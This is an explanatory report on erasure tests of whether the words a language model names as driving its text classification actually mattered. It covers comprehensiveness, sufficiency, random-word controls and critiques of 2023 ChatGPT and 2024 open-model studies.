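# Erasure tests of the words a language model says drove its classification

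## How an erasure test works and what its two scores mean

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives it. It can also classify text if the user pastes in a film review, a comment or a pair of sentences and asks for a label. Because the model replies in ordinary language, the user can also ask why it chose that label. A model's explanation of its own answer is called a self-explanation. In text classification, it is often a short list of the input words that supposedly mattered most.

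A model labels this fifteen-word review positive: "I laughed all the way through; the acting is superb and the ending is moving." When the user asks for the two most important words, the model names "superb" and "moving". Most readers would have picked the same two words without knowing anything about the model, so the fact that the choice looks sensible is little evidence of how the model arrived at the label.

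An erasure test checks the list against the model's behaviour. The tester takes "superb" and "moving" out of the review, gives the rest to the model in a new session and measures how much the answer changes. If the model relied on those words, its confidence that the review is positive should drop.

Erasure tests predate chat models. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016), Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single words from sentences and recorded the change in a neural network's score for the correct label. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave the test two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each label. A survey, *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), calls the scores "widely adopted", and *SAE-Audit* (2026) applies them to passages that language models quote to support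 predictions about clinical trials. DeYoung and colleagues mostly scored words that a separate procedure had picked out, but a chat model under test can supply the words itself.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The test relies on a distinction between plausibility and faithfulness drawn by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's answer. An explanation can have either quality without the other. In their example, a judge reads a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation shows how the model reached it. A persuasive but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. They also note that a text generator trained on explanations written by people learns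 to produce plausible explanations, which are not guaranteed to be faithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by reading it, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Human judges end up rating plausibility instead. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People using that system would make better decisions, since sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to what the model used.

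They also want correct labels kept out of the test, because a wrong answer needs explaining as much as a right one. ERASER's scores are accordingly based on the label the model gave, even if it is wrong. Li and colleagues used the correct label in 2016, which suits the different purpose of finding words that help the model answer correctly and words whose removal would improve its answer.

There is some direct evidence that a match with human judgment is at most weakly related to performance in an erasure test. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, took words that two automatic procedures had picked as important and measured their overlap with the words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They compared that overlap with how well the words did against random ones in an erasure test. Across three models on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the classifier decides whether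 the second sentence follows from the first, the correlation stayed between -0.04 and 0.04. With about 400 examples per model, the study could easily have missed a true correlation under 0.14, so the result rules out a strong link but not a weak one.

Finally, Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

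### The steps of the test

*Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) describes a procedure for chat models that only requires sending prompts and reading replies. The erasure test of named words below follows that procedure and adds a random-word control.

1. The tester gives the model a text with a fixed classification prompt and records the label, together with a score for that label if one is available.
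2. The tester asks for the words. The model may list the most important ones, put a number on every word, or write a redaction explanation, which is a copy of the text in which the model itself has replaced the words it says it needed with a marker such as [REDACTED].
3. The tester removes the named words, either by deleting them or by putting a marker in their place. A redaction explanation arrives with this step already done.
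4. The tester opens a new session and submits the reduced text with the classification prompt from step 1.
5. The tester compares the new answer with the original one, then repeats the removal with the same number of randomly chosen words.

The new session matters because a chat model's reply depends on the whole conversation so far. Madsen and colleagues warn that in the old session, the model may change its label only because an earlier request showed which outcome the user wanted. The model could also still use the complete review from earlier in the conversation.

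The prompt also has to stay the same, because changing the instructions effectively changes the model under test (Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues, 2023, *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*). If the original prompt asked for a label and an explanation together, the second run must ask for both too, and the tester discards the second explanation.

Tests differ in how they let the model respond to a text with missing words. Madsen and colleagues tell the model that some words may be missing and let it answer "unknown". Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to classify incomplete sentences, and instructed it to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense. Losing the decisive words can therefore lead the model to abstain in Madsen's test but can only lead to a lower score or the opposite label in Huang's, so their results are not directly comparable. In both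 tests, the model may also be reacting to how odd a text with gaps looks, whichever words are missing.

Madsen and colleagues argue that a failed check is less informative than a passed one, because another phrasing of the request might have drawn out words that pass. They still regard even one failing phrasing as a serious problem, since ordinary users will not try several. A model that classified reviews and explained its classifications much as people do would pass many of these checks without any access to its own workings, because the test measures whether the named words matter to the answer, not how the model came to name them.

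### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and flip rate

Let x be the full text, r the named words, and f the model's score for the label it originally gave to x. The label stays fixed throughout. If the model called the full review positive, f remains the score for "positive" in every later run, even one in which the model switches to "negative". DeYoung and colleagues then define:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

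sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the tester removes the named words, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when the tester keeps only the named words. Despite the name, lower sufficiency is better, and a value near zero means that the named words support the label nearly as well as the whole text does. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) adds that sufficiency may also reflect the importance of the surrounding words, since the tester removes them.

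Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the words it supposedly relied on were removed. Some papers also reverse the scale. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) subtracts the sufficiency loss from 1, so that high values are good, and counts any negative loss as zero. Readers need to check whether high or low values are good in each paper before comparing scores.

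In ERASER, f is the probability that the classifier assigns to the label. Huang and colleagues could not read ChatGPT's internal probabilities, so they used the confidence that the model wrote out as a number between 0 and 1. Their f is therefore itself a kind of self-report, and is coarser than a true probability.

When a procedure gives every word a number, the tester must decide how many words to remove. DeYoung and colleagues offer two methods. The simpler one is to remove as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. The other is to remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the falls, which avoids choosing a single cut-off.

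average comprehensiveness = (d0 + d1 + d5 + d10 + d20 + d50) / 6

Here d10 stands for the fall after removing the top 10 per cent, and so on. The published formula has six terms for five removal sizes. The extra term, d0, presumably covers removing nothing, which adds zero. If the five falls for a text were 0.02, 0.10, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.44, they would add up to 1.00, and dividing by six would give an average of 0.17. An ERASER average therefore tends to be small compared with the fall from one large removal, and the two should not share a column. The film reviews in ERASER average 774 tokens, so the smallest removal takes out about 8 tokens and the largest about 387. The averaging needs a ranking, so it does not work for an unranked list of two or three words. Huang and colleagues score such lists at a single removal size.

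Flip rate, a cruder measure, is the share of inputs whose predicted label changes after the tester removes the words. It works even with a model that returns only a label. *Towards Transparent AI* lists two related measures: whether the label flips when the single most informative token is removed, and what fraction of the tokens must be removed before it flips. Li and colleagues had already trained a system to search for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision.

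### A worked example

The figures below are invented to show how the definitions apply to the fifteen-word review. The score for "positive" is f, and the label changes at 0.5.

| What the model reads | f | Fall from the full review |
|---|---|---|
| The full review | 0.92 | |
| The review without "superb" and "moving" | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| Only "superb" and "moving" | 0.88 | 0.04 |
| The review without two random words, averaged over several draws | 0.89 | 0.03 |

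Comprehensiveness is 0.31 and sufficiency is 0.04. Removing two random words gives a comprehensiveness of only 0.03, which is 0.28 lower than for the named words. By these measures, the model used the words it named.

But at 0.61 the label is still positive, presumably because "I laughed all the way through" remains. A tester who recorded only labels would count this review as a failure, just as if the model had named uninformative words such as "the" and "is". A borderline review whose score fell from 0.52 to 0.48 would count as a flip, although the score changed by only 0.04. Flip rate therefore depends on how close the texts are to the boundary as well as on the quality of the named words.

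The scores also depend on the model's score for an empty input. Carton and colleagues call the gap between f for the full text and f for an empty input the null difference, and divide by it. If the model gave "positive" a score of 0.50 on an empty review, the null difference would be 0.92 − 0.50 = 0.42. Deleting the two words then removed 0.31 / 0.42, or 74 per cent, of the review's contribution, and the two words alone preserve (0.88 − 0.50) / 0.42, or 90 per cent. If the model leaned towards "positive" even on an empty input, the same raw falls would be a larger share of the text's contribution.

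### Reading the two scores together

A tester hopes for high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency loss, which mean that the model's confidence in its answer drops when the named words are removed and stays about the same when only those words are kept. Other combinations are harder to interpret, and Carton and colleagues give real examples of them, using words marked by human annotators. This report gives their sufficiency values as losses, as ERASER does.

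Low comprehensiveness with a good sufficiency score usually points to redundant evidence. One Wikipedia comment in their data contained two personal attacks, but the annotator had marked only one. Keeping only the marked attack preserved the classifier's answer, with a loss of 0.0. Deleting it changed the score by just 0.001 because the other attack remained. Judging the marked words by comprehensiveness alone would have wrongly suggested that they were poor evidence.

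Words can also be necessary without being enough. "I expected a dull film and it is anything but" becomes a complaint without its last two words, but "anything but" on its own expresses no opinion of a film. Carton and colleagues give the example of a pair of sentences in which a man "sits" on a couch and then "is laying down" on it. Removing "sits" and "laying" made the classifier's score collapse, giving a comprehensiveness of 0.999. Keeping only those two words also made it collapse, giving a loss of 0.998. They attribute this to the classifier not having learned that the two words should be enough to establish a contradiction.

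When both scores are poor, the simplest explanation is that the named words had little to do with the answer. A less serious explanation is that the list omits something essential. For the claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, annotators had marked the evidence but left out the album's title. The loss was 0.995 with only the marked words kept, and just 0.224 with them removed.

These awkward cases arise because erasure treats each part of a text as contributing separately to the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg call this the linearity assumption and decline to endorse it. The assumption fails when words repeat or depend on one another. To see how common that is, Carton and colleagues randomly dropped a growing share of the words in each human highlight and measured how quickly the two scores worsened. In two sets of film reviews and in the Wikipedia comments, sufficiency held up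 well as more words were dropped, but comprehensiveness fell fast, which they attribute to redundancy. Huang and colleagues and Madsen and colleagues both test self-explanations on film reviews, where a modest comprehensiveness score may be due as much to repetition in the reviews as to badly chosen words.

A good sufficiency score can also be uninformative. Carton and colleagues give the example of a harmless comment, "makes sense . have a good one .", in which annotators marked no words as an attack. The drop was only 0.029 when none of the words were kept, because the classifier answers "no attack" when given no text. A label like this depends on something being absent, so there may be no word to name as the reason for it.

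### Attribution methods

The experiments compare the words a model names with words picked by attribution methods, which are separate procedures that score each input word's influence on the answer. Three kinds of attribution method recur in the experiments.

Occlusion is an erasure test run one word at a time. It scores each word w by how much f falls when w is removed, which is f(x) − f(x without w). If two words each make the other redundant, both get low scores.

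*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many copies of the text with random words missing and records the model's answer to each. It then fits a small linear formula to those answers, counting copies close to the original more heavily, and uses the formula's weights as the word scores.

Gradient attribution uses partial derivatives to calculate how sharply a label's score would change if the numbers representing a word changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) computed these derivatives for images with a single backward pass through the network, but the method needs access to the model's internals, which closed commercial models do not allow.

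Occlusion and LIME have an advantage in an erasure test. They are already based on the model's responses to texts with words missing, sometimes hundreds of them, whereas a self-explanation can come from a single reply.

### Why the test needs random words

Removing almost any words from a text can damage it, so a tester can interpret a fall of 0.31 only by comparing it with the fall from removing the same amount of text at random. That baseline varies by dataset and model. DeYoung and colleagues measured it by giving tokens random importance scores, repeating the process ten times. The table shows some of their averaged results for one classifier design. "Attention" refers to the weights the network assigns to each word when processing the text.

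| Dataset | Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
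| | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On the film reviews, both methods clearly beat chance. On the fact-checking data, the words with the most attention scored about the same as random ones. On the sentence pairs, attention scored 0.105 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.081 for random words, and did worse than chance on sufficiency. Without the random rows, that 0.105 would look nearly as good as attention's 0.129 on film reviews.

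Basu and Chakraborty make the comparison text by text. They keep the top 20 per cent of tokens and draw 50 random sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of those random sets that the chosen words beat. In their example, "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 46 of 50 random sets for the label of a short positive review, a win rate of 92 per cent, which they describe as strong faithfulness. Their formula puts the probability of doing that well by luck at (1 + 4) / 51, or about 0.10, so one short text proves little and strong evidence requires hundreds of texts. When words were removed by deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, English dataset and method had a win rate below 50 per cent. The methods chose words using attention or gradients. Most of the failures came from gradients, which often ranked function words at the start of a sentence highest.

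They also compared raw comprehensiveness with win rates for removing sentences from a model's written reasoning. For one large Llama model on a sentiment task, raw comprehensiveness was 0.86 and the win rate was 20 per cent. Removing almost any sentences changed the answer, and removing the chosen ones changed it less often than removing random ones. The effect should be milder in a word-level test because words are smaller than sentences, but the same arithmetic applies.

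A tester can express the comparison as a difference, as in the invented example, or as a ratio. *SAE-Audit* divides the change from deleting cited passages by the change from deleting random passages matched in number and length. Under its method, a faithful explanation should score above 1. In the example, the ratio would be 0.31 / 0.03, or about 10. Ratios become unstable when the change from random deletion is close to zero, as on one ERASER dataset of medical articles, where it was −0.001. Sufficiency needs its own control, in which the tester keeps only random words.

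Equal length matters because a longer list tends to score better whatever words are on it. Carton and colleagues note that a highlight with many irrelevant words can do well on both scores, with the entire text as the extreme case. If the model had named all fifteen words of the review, and an empty review again scored 0.50, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.31 to 0.42 and sufficiency would improve from 0.04 to zero, so a useless explanation would beat a good one on both scores. A control of equal length removes this advantage, because randomly drawing fifteen words from fifteen gives the same list and the excess over random is zero. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge the same loophole for redaction explanations, where a model could pass by redacting the whole paragraph, though they did not see this happen.

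The control is still easy to beat. Most words drawn at random from an English sentence are ones like "the", "is" and "way", so a model can do better just by naming words that carry some meaning. In a short text, the random draws also include the named words fairly often, which makes the control slightly harder to beat. In the fifteen-word review, 27 of the 105 possible pairs include "superb" or "moving". Random content words would be a stricter comparison, and the words that occlusion or LIME picks from the same text would be stricter still.

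## ChatGPT scores the words of 100 film-review sentences (2023)

In October 2023, Huang and colleagues released what they call the first rigorous study of a chat model scoring the words of its own input. They had ChatGPT label 100 film-review sentences as positive or negative and score how much each word contributed to the label, then compared these explanations with those from occlusion and LIME. All three methods did about equally well in erasure tests. Huang and colleagues conclude that self-explanations perform "on par" with the older methods at a much lower cost. But ChatGPT's answers changed so little when words were removed that the similar results are weak evidence that any of the explanations were good.

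### Four ways of asking

Huang and colleagues drew the sentences at random from the test portion of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of short film-review texts rated from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). They split the ratings at 0.5, so lukewarm sentences with no obvious label stayed in. They used only 100 sentences because the full set of experiments took about half an hour per sentence. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model always pick its most likely next word.

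ChatGPT received four prompts, which differed in format and in whether they asked for the explanation before the label (explanation-first) or after it (prediction-first). A chat model writes from left to right, so its label can depend on the written explanation only if the explanation comes first.

In one format, ChatGPT scored every word and punctuation mark from -1 (negative sentiment) to 1 (positive sentiment). For the sentence "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", it gave 0.75 to "entertainment" and "education", 0.5 to "Offers" and "rare", and 0 to everything else. The researchers had ChatGPT write the scores as a Python list so that a program could read them. They worried that such an unnatural format might make the scores less faithful, and that people could not produce scores like these either.

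The other format therefore required only a short list of the most important words, which the paper calls top-k. The published formula for the list's length never gives more than one word, but this must be a misprint, because the sample prompt has a list of three words for a sentence of 19 tokens. A list was presumably about a fifth as long as its sentence. The top-k prompts also included an instruction to rank the words from most to least positive. This makes sense for a positive review, but for a negative one it is unclear whether the negative words should come first or last.

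In the erasure tests, the researchers deleted words outright and left no marker in the gap.

### What the number f measures

The score f in these tests is the confidence that ChatGPT writes out, because the researchers could not read its word probabilities. OpenAI added them to its chat interface two months later (OpenAI, *Using logprobs*, 2023).

It is not entirely clear what the confidence number measures. The researchers asked ChatGPT for a label, 1 or 0, and for its confidence "in the score you chose", which means confidence in the label. ChatGPT seems to have interpreted the request that way. It gave a negative label, with a confidence of 0.7, to a sentence about a film whose star spends the whole story in a coma. But the rule for counting a flipped label in the top-k tests treats f as positivity, with a value above 0.5 meaning a positive review. Under that rule, a raw 0.7 would make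 the coma sentence positive. If the researchers had scored every negative review this way, they could hardly have reported accuracies of 80 to 92 per cent.

They may have subtracted the confidence for negative labels from 1, but they describe no such step, and their published examples do not show whether they did. A sentence beginning "A hideous, confusing spectacle" has an f of 0.00. That fits f being a measure of positivity, since ChatGPT would hardly have had zero confidence in calling the sentence negative. Another sentence, about a story that "flattens instead of sharpens", has an f of 0.70. That fits f being the confidence in a negative label, unless ChatGPT mistook the sentence for praise.

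For favourable reviews, f is the same whether it means confidence in the label or positivity. For hostile reviews, deleting the negative words should lower confidence in the label but raise positivity. If f is positivity, a review that starts at 0.00 cannot fall any lower, so its comprehensiveness cannot be above zero whichever words are deleted. Hostile reviews would then lower the average for every method, which makes the absolute values hard to interpret.

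### The scores beside occlusion and LIME

For the full word scores, Huang and colleagues took their definitions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency from *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022). The tester deletes words one at a time, from most to least important, until none remain, and records f after each deletion. Comprehensiveness is the average fall in f over the whole sequence, including the untouched sentence and the empty one. Sufficiency is the average shortfall in f when the tester starts with an empty text and adds the words back, most important first.

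The researchers treat each prompt as a separate model, so the useful comparisons are within each half of this table. The last two columns show the share of labels that flipped when the top word was removed, and the average share of words that had to be removed before the label flipped.

| Prompt | Words ranked by | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Flips, top word removed | Share removed before a flip (lower is better) |
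|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.25 | 16% | 55% |
| | Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 18% | 57% |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 13% | 50% |
| Prediction first | ChatGPT | 0.27 | 0.22 | 7% | 56% |
| | Occlusion | 0.20 | 0.23 | 14% | 64% |
| | LIME | 0.27 | 0.20 | 10% | 56% |

ChatGPT's own scores tie with LIME or beat it slightly on comprehensiveness, and LIME is slightly ahead on sufficiency. Occlusion flips the most labels with a single deletion, but this test favors it unfairly because its rankings come from single deletions. The table has no error bars. With 100 sentences, a flip rate of 16 per cent has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so most of the differences in flip rate could be chance.

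A fifth measure, the rank correlation between each word's score and the effect of deleting that word alone, stayed between -0.03 and 0.02 for all three methods. Occlusion should get 1 by definition, because its word scores are those effects, but it got 0.00 and -0.02. This measure therefore cannot be used to tell good explanations from bad ones.

The short lists did no better. Each fall below comes from removing the whole list at once, or keeping only the list.

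| Prompt | Words chosen by | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation first | ChatGPT's short list | 0.10 | 0.27 | 34% |
| | ChatGPT's full scores | 0.11 | 0.32 | 32% |
| | Occlusion | 0.16 | 0.34 | 29% |
| | LIME | 0.17 | 0.28 | 40% |
| Prediction first | ChatGPT's short list | 0.11 | 0.25 | 31% |
| | ChatGPT's full scores | 0.11 | 0.30 | 29% |
| | Occlusion | 0.11 | 0.29 | 17% |
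| | LIME | 0.18 | 0.26 | 31% |

The short lists have the best sufficiency in both halves, while LIME has clearly better comprehensiveness. This may be because ChatGPT listed words that express an opinion by themselves, while LIME more often found words whose removal the rest of the sentence could not compensate for. The authors say only that no method is best overall, and they advise caution because explanations in ordinary conversations usually consist of a few highlighted words.

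A forced choice between two labels limits how high the flip rates can go, so they may look low. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) later tested Gemma and Llama 3 models on a two-label sentiment task, where hiding the entire text flipped the label only half the time.

The clearest difference between the methods is how much computation they need. By default, LIME's standard software queries the model on 5,000 altered copies of each text. Huang and colleagues cut that to ten copies per token, an average of 183 per sentence, and each explanation still took about 20 minutes. ChatGPT produced its own explanation in the same reply as the label, so they suggest self-explanations as a substitute for LIME that needs less computation. But their LIME used a small fraction of its usual number of copies, and matching it supports self-explanations only if LIME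 found the right words.

### Asking for an explanation lowered accuracy

ChatGPT classified the sentences best when nobody asked it to explain.

| What ChatGPT had to write | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 92% |
| Label, then a score for every word | 88% |
| A score for every word, then label | 85% |
| Label, then a short list of words | 83% |
| A short list of words, then label | 80% |

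The researchers suggest that scores for separate words cannot capture the reasoning behind a judgment of sentiment, so a model does worse when it has to base its label on them. That could explain why accuracy is lower when the explanation comes first. It cannot explain the drop from 92 to 88 per cent, because in that case ChatGPT wrote the label before it scored any words. If that drop is real, the wording of the prompt must have caused it. A gap of four sentences in 100 could easily be chance, though a gap of twelve is harder to dismiss. The label-only prompt also left out the instruction for ChatGPT to do its best whether or not the sentence made sense, so the request for an explanation may not account for the whole difference.

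*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (2026) reports a similar drop in models that classify images, whose accuracy fell steadily as the explanations they had to give became more complex. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025), language models given machine-written explanations as extra input did no better at classification in most cases than those given none. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (2025) reports consistent gains from training models on labels together with explanations, but training with random strings of words in place of the explanations also raised accuracy. At least part of the benefit therefore did not come from the explanations' content.

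*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites changes in accuracy like ChatGPT's as a reason to doubt that a model's explanation and its ordinary decision come from the same process. ChatGPT was 92 per cent accurate when asked only for a label, but the word lists in this study explain the less accurate labels it gave when also asked for an explanation.

Because the top-k prompts amount to yet another model, Huang and colleagues say they treat the resulting short lists as if an outside method had produced them for the model that scores every word. Yet the accuracies printed above the top-k results, 80 and 83 per cent, are those of the top-k prompts. If the paper's description is right, this part of the study did not test self-explanations in the strict sense.

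### An answer that hardly moves

The numbers ChatGPT wrote tended to be round and often stayed the same after a deletion. Huang and colleagues print one full sequence, for the explanation-first prompt, but do not say which method set the order of the deletions.

| Latest deletion | What ChatGPT read | f |
|---|---|---|
| None | One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever. | 0.90 |
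| "ever" | One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.90 |
| "greatest" | One of the family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.80 |
| "family-oriented" | One of the, fantasy-adventure movies. | 0.80 |
| "fantasy-adventure" | One of the, movies. | 0.80 |
| "One" | of the, movies. | 0.50 |
| The full stop, "movies", "of" and "the", in turn | Finally, a lone comma | 0.50 each time |

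Deleting "greatest" lowered f by only 0.10, although almost any reader would name it as the word that makes this sentence positive. Deleting "One" lowered f by 0.30. The most likely reason is that "One of the … movies" still sounds like praise with a word missing, and that the praise disappears once "One" is deleted. Huang and colleagues similarly think the general pattern arises because ChatGPT infers the missing words and treats the gaps as typing errors, as people do. If so, ChatGPT may still have used "greatest" when it was there, despite the small fall in f after its deletion.

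The sequence also shows that the scores had a narrow range. Counting the empty text at the end, and assuming f stays at 0.50 there, the eleven falls add up to 2.7, which gives a comprehensiveness of 0.25. Even a perfect ranking, whose first deletion took f straight to 0.50, would score only 0.36 if f never dropped below 0.50. The average of 0.27 on the prediction-first prompt could therefore be fairly good or poor, depending on how far f could fall on the other sentences.

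Across the 100 sentences, deleting a single word left f exactly unchanged for 82.6 per cent of words with the explanation-first prompt and 54.5 per cent with the prediction-first prompt. The sentences averaged 18.2 words, so occlusion found an effect for only about three words per sentence with the first prompt and eight with the second. The other words tied at zero, and the researchers broke ties at random.

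ChatGPT's own word scores had the same problem. They took an average of 2.72 different values per sentence when ChatGPT explained first and 5.69 when it predicted first. Many words therefore tied, so a large part of each ranking was random. This alone would push the methods' results closer together.

Huang and colleagues tried to get finer word scores by including worked examples with values such as 0.825 and -0.392 in the prompt. ChatGPT's scores became less round, but it still used few different values, and it copied some from the examples. In the reply they print, 15 of 25 tokens, including "absolute" and "top", have a score of 0.033, which was the score of "the" in one of the examples. They call this imitation "fundamentally flawed" because the scores should reflect the model's own reasoning. They kept the prompts without examples.

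### Written confidence in later models

Other models also round their confidence scores. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models, including GPT-4, for their confidence in answers to several kinds of question. Most replies fell between 80 and 100 per cent, typically in multiples of five. The researchers compare this to the way people talk about confidence. The six newer models in *Rescaling confidence* (2026), including GPT-5.2, used only 15 to 28 of the 101 whole numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) also found that the answers of Qwen3-32B, an open model, bunched at a few values on a two-label version of the same film-review collection. Smaller models can be worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites models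 of 3 to 9 billion parameters that reported near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time, whether or not they were right.

Madsen and colleagues attribute the failure of the 2023 approach partly to uncalibrated confidence scores, which did not match how often the model was right, and used plain labels instead. Poor calibration is probably the lesser problem. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports that large chat models often state confidences that are better calibrated than their internal probabilities. However, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that other comparisons favour the probabilities, and that the result can depend on how calibration is measured.

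An erasure test instead needs f to register small changes, because it subtracts one f from another for nearly identical texts. A model that is right exactly 90 per cent of the time when it writes 0.9 could still write 0.9 before and after every deletion. *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) draws the same distinction for setting decision thresholds. It found that written confidence ranked cases surprisingly well but took too few distinct values for fine control, and that token probabilities were finer-grained.

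### Poor measurement or poor explanations

Huang and colleagues also checked how far the methods agreed on which words mattered, and every pair disagreed strongly. Methods that pick different words would normally be expected to get different scores, but these scored nearly the same. The researchers suggest that their tests may lack the power to separate good explanations from bad ones, or that every method may have been mediocre and missed a much better explanation.

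Earlier results on the same film-review collection make it plausible that the 2023 tests lacked the power to separate methods. Zhou and Shah used the same definitions on RoBERTa, an older language model trained as a classifier, whose probabilities change gradually as words are removed. Their comprehensiveness scores ranged from 0.327 for a gradient method to 0.682 for LIME. The formulas can therefore separate methods when the model's output changes smoothly, so the problem in 2023 came more from ChatGPT's rounded numbers than from the formulas.

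Besides weakening the test, the rounding may have made the explanations mediocre. Occlusion and LIME compute their word scores from f, so if f does not change for four words in five, both methods have little information to use. Zhou and Shah searched directly for the word order with the best scores, and on RoBERTa it beat LIME. The same search on ChatGPT would have shown how much the three methods' scores could be improved, but it would have needed many more queries.

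A more basic difficulty, according to Herrewijnen and colleagues, is that language models can still predict a sentiment after every opinionated word is removed, apparently by relying on prior knowledge. This could count against the explanation, since the words it cites turned out not to matter. They acknowledge this reading but still conclude that removing words is an unreliable test for such models. The deletion sequence gives their objection some support, because a model that can guess "greatest" from the surrounding words will keep its answer even if it used the word. But the answer would also stay the same if the model had named irrelevant words, so an unchanged answer alone cannot show whether the model used the words it named.

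### The missing random words

None of the main results includes a random-word control. Zhou and Shah included one on RoBERTa, where deleting words in random order gave a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212. ChatGPT's self-explanations scored similarly, with 0.19 and 0.25 when the explanation came first, and 0.27 and 0.22 when the prediction came first. This suggests that the missing control matters, but the comparison is only a warning because the two sets of figures come from different models with different kinds of f.

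Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness gives a fairer check from the published numbers. For words in random order, the difference should be about zero, whatever model or f the tester uses. Deleting 5 random words from an 18-word sentence leaves 13 random words, and adding 13 random words to an empty text gives the same kind of text. Since both scores average over every length from the full sentence to nothing, they have the same expected value. On RoBERTa, the difference was 0.006 for random words and 0.649 for LIME.

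| Words ranked by | Explanation first | Prediction first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | -0.06 | 0.05 |
| Occlusion | -0.11 | -0.03 |
| LIME | -0.05 | 0.07 |

All three methods fall below the random level when the explanation comes first. With the prediction first, ChatGPT's scores and LIME's are slightly above it. These differences are small and, without error bars, cannot be distinguished from noise. ChatGPT's negative figure could also result from how its words were ranked. Its word scores run from negative to positive sentiment, so if f is confidence in the label, ranking them from high to low would put the wrong words first in every negative review. That mistake would not affect occlusion and LIME, which derive their rankings from f itself, yet they do no better. The full word scores therefore provide no good evidence that the words ChatGPT rated highest mattered more than words taken in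 random order.

This shortcut does not work for the short lists, because removing three words and keeping three words leave texts of very different lengths. ChatGPT's choices in these lists may well have beaten chance. If only about three words in an 18-word sentence affect f on their own, as with the explanation-first prompt, three words picked at random would include none of them more than half the time, and the comprehensiveness of 0.10 could be well above the random level. But words can also matter in combination, and nobody measured the effect of deleting three random words.

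Scoring one random order of the words takes fewer than 40 queries for a sentence of average length, compared with the 183 that LIME needed for a single explanation. Scoring a few such orders per sentence would have shown whether ChatGPT's words did better than chance and how much the scores vary by luck. Determining whether a poor result came from the test or the explanations would also have required a search for the best words.

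## Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral redact the words they say they need (2024)

Huang and colleagues relied on a confidence number that ChatGPT wrote out, which often stayed the same when words were removed. In August 2024, Madsen and colleagues published a study that looked only at the label. They let the model answer "unknown", and counted an explanation as faithful only if the model could no longer classify the text without the words it had chosen. They tested five open chat models on four datasets. The results depended so heavily on the model, the task and the form of the explanation that Madsen and colleagues advise against trusting self-explanations in general. But they do not report removing random words instead, so their results do not show how much the choice of words contributed to a pass.

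### "Unknown" in place of a confidence score

For film reviews, the model must classify the sentiment of a paragraph as "positive", "negative", "neutral" or "unknown". The prompt includes a notice that [REDACTED] may replace some words. The model gets the same prompt with the original and the redacted review, so it can answer "unknown" both times.

Between the two classifications, the model writes its explanation in a separate session, in one of two forms. In the listing form, it names the most important words, "such that without these words the sentiment can not be determined", and a script replaces every match in the review with the marker. In the redaction form, the prompt sets the same condition, but the model copies out the review and inserts the markers itself. Madsen and colleagues suggest that redaction may be easier because language models probably have built-in mechanisms for copying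 text. The study also tests counterfactual edits, in which the model rewrites a text to change its label.

Huang and colleagues told ChatGPT to do its best with sentences that had missing words. Madsen's team instead tests whether a model declines to classify such sentences, as it should if it needed the missing words. A tester can see this from the reply alone, so the test works with any model that returns text and doesn't depend on confidence numbers, which may be rounded or badly calibrated.

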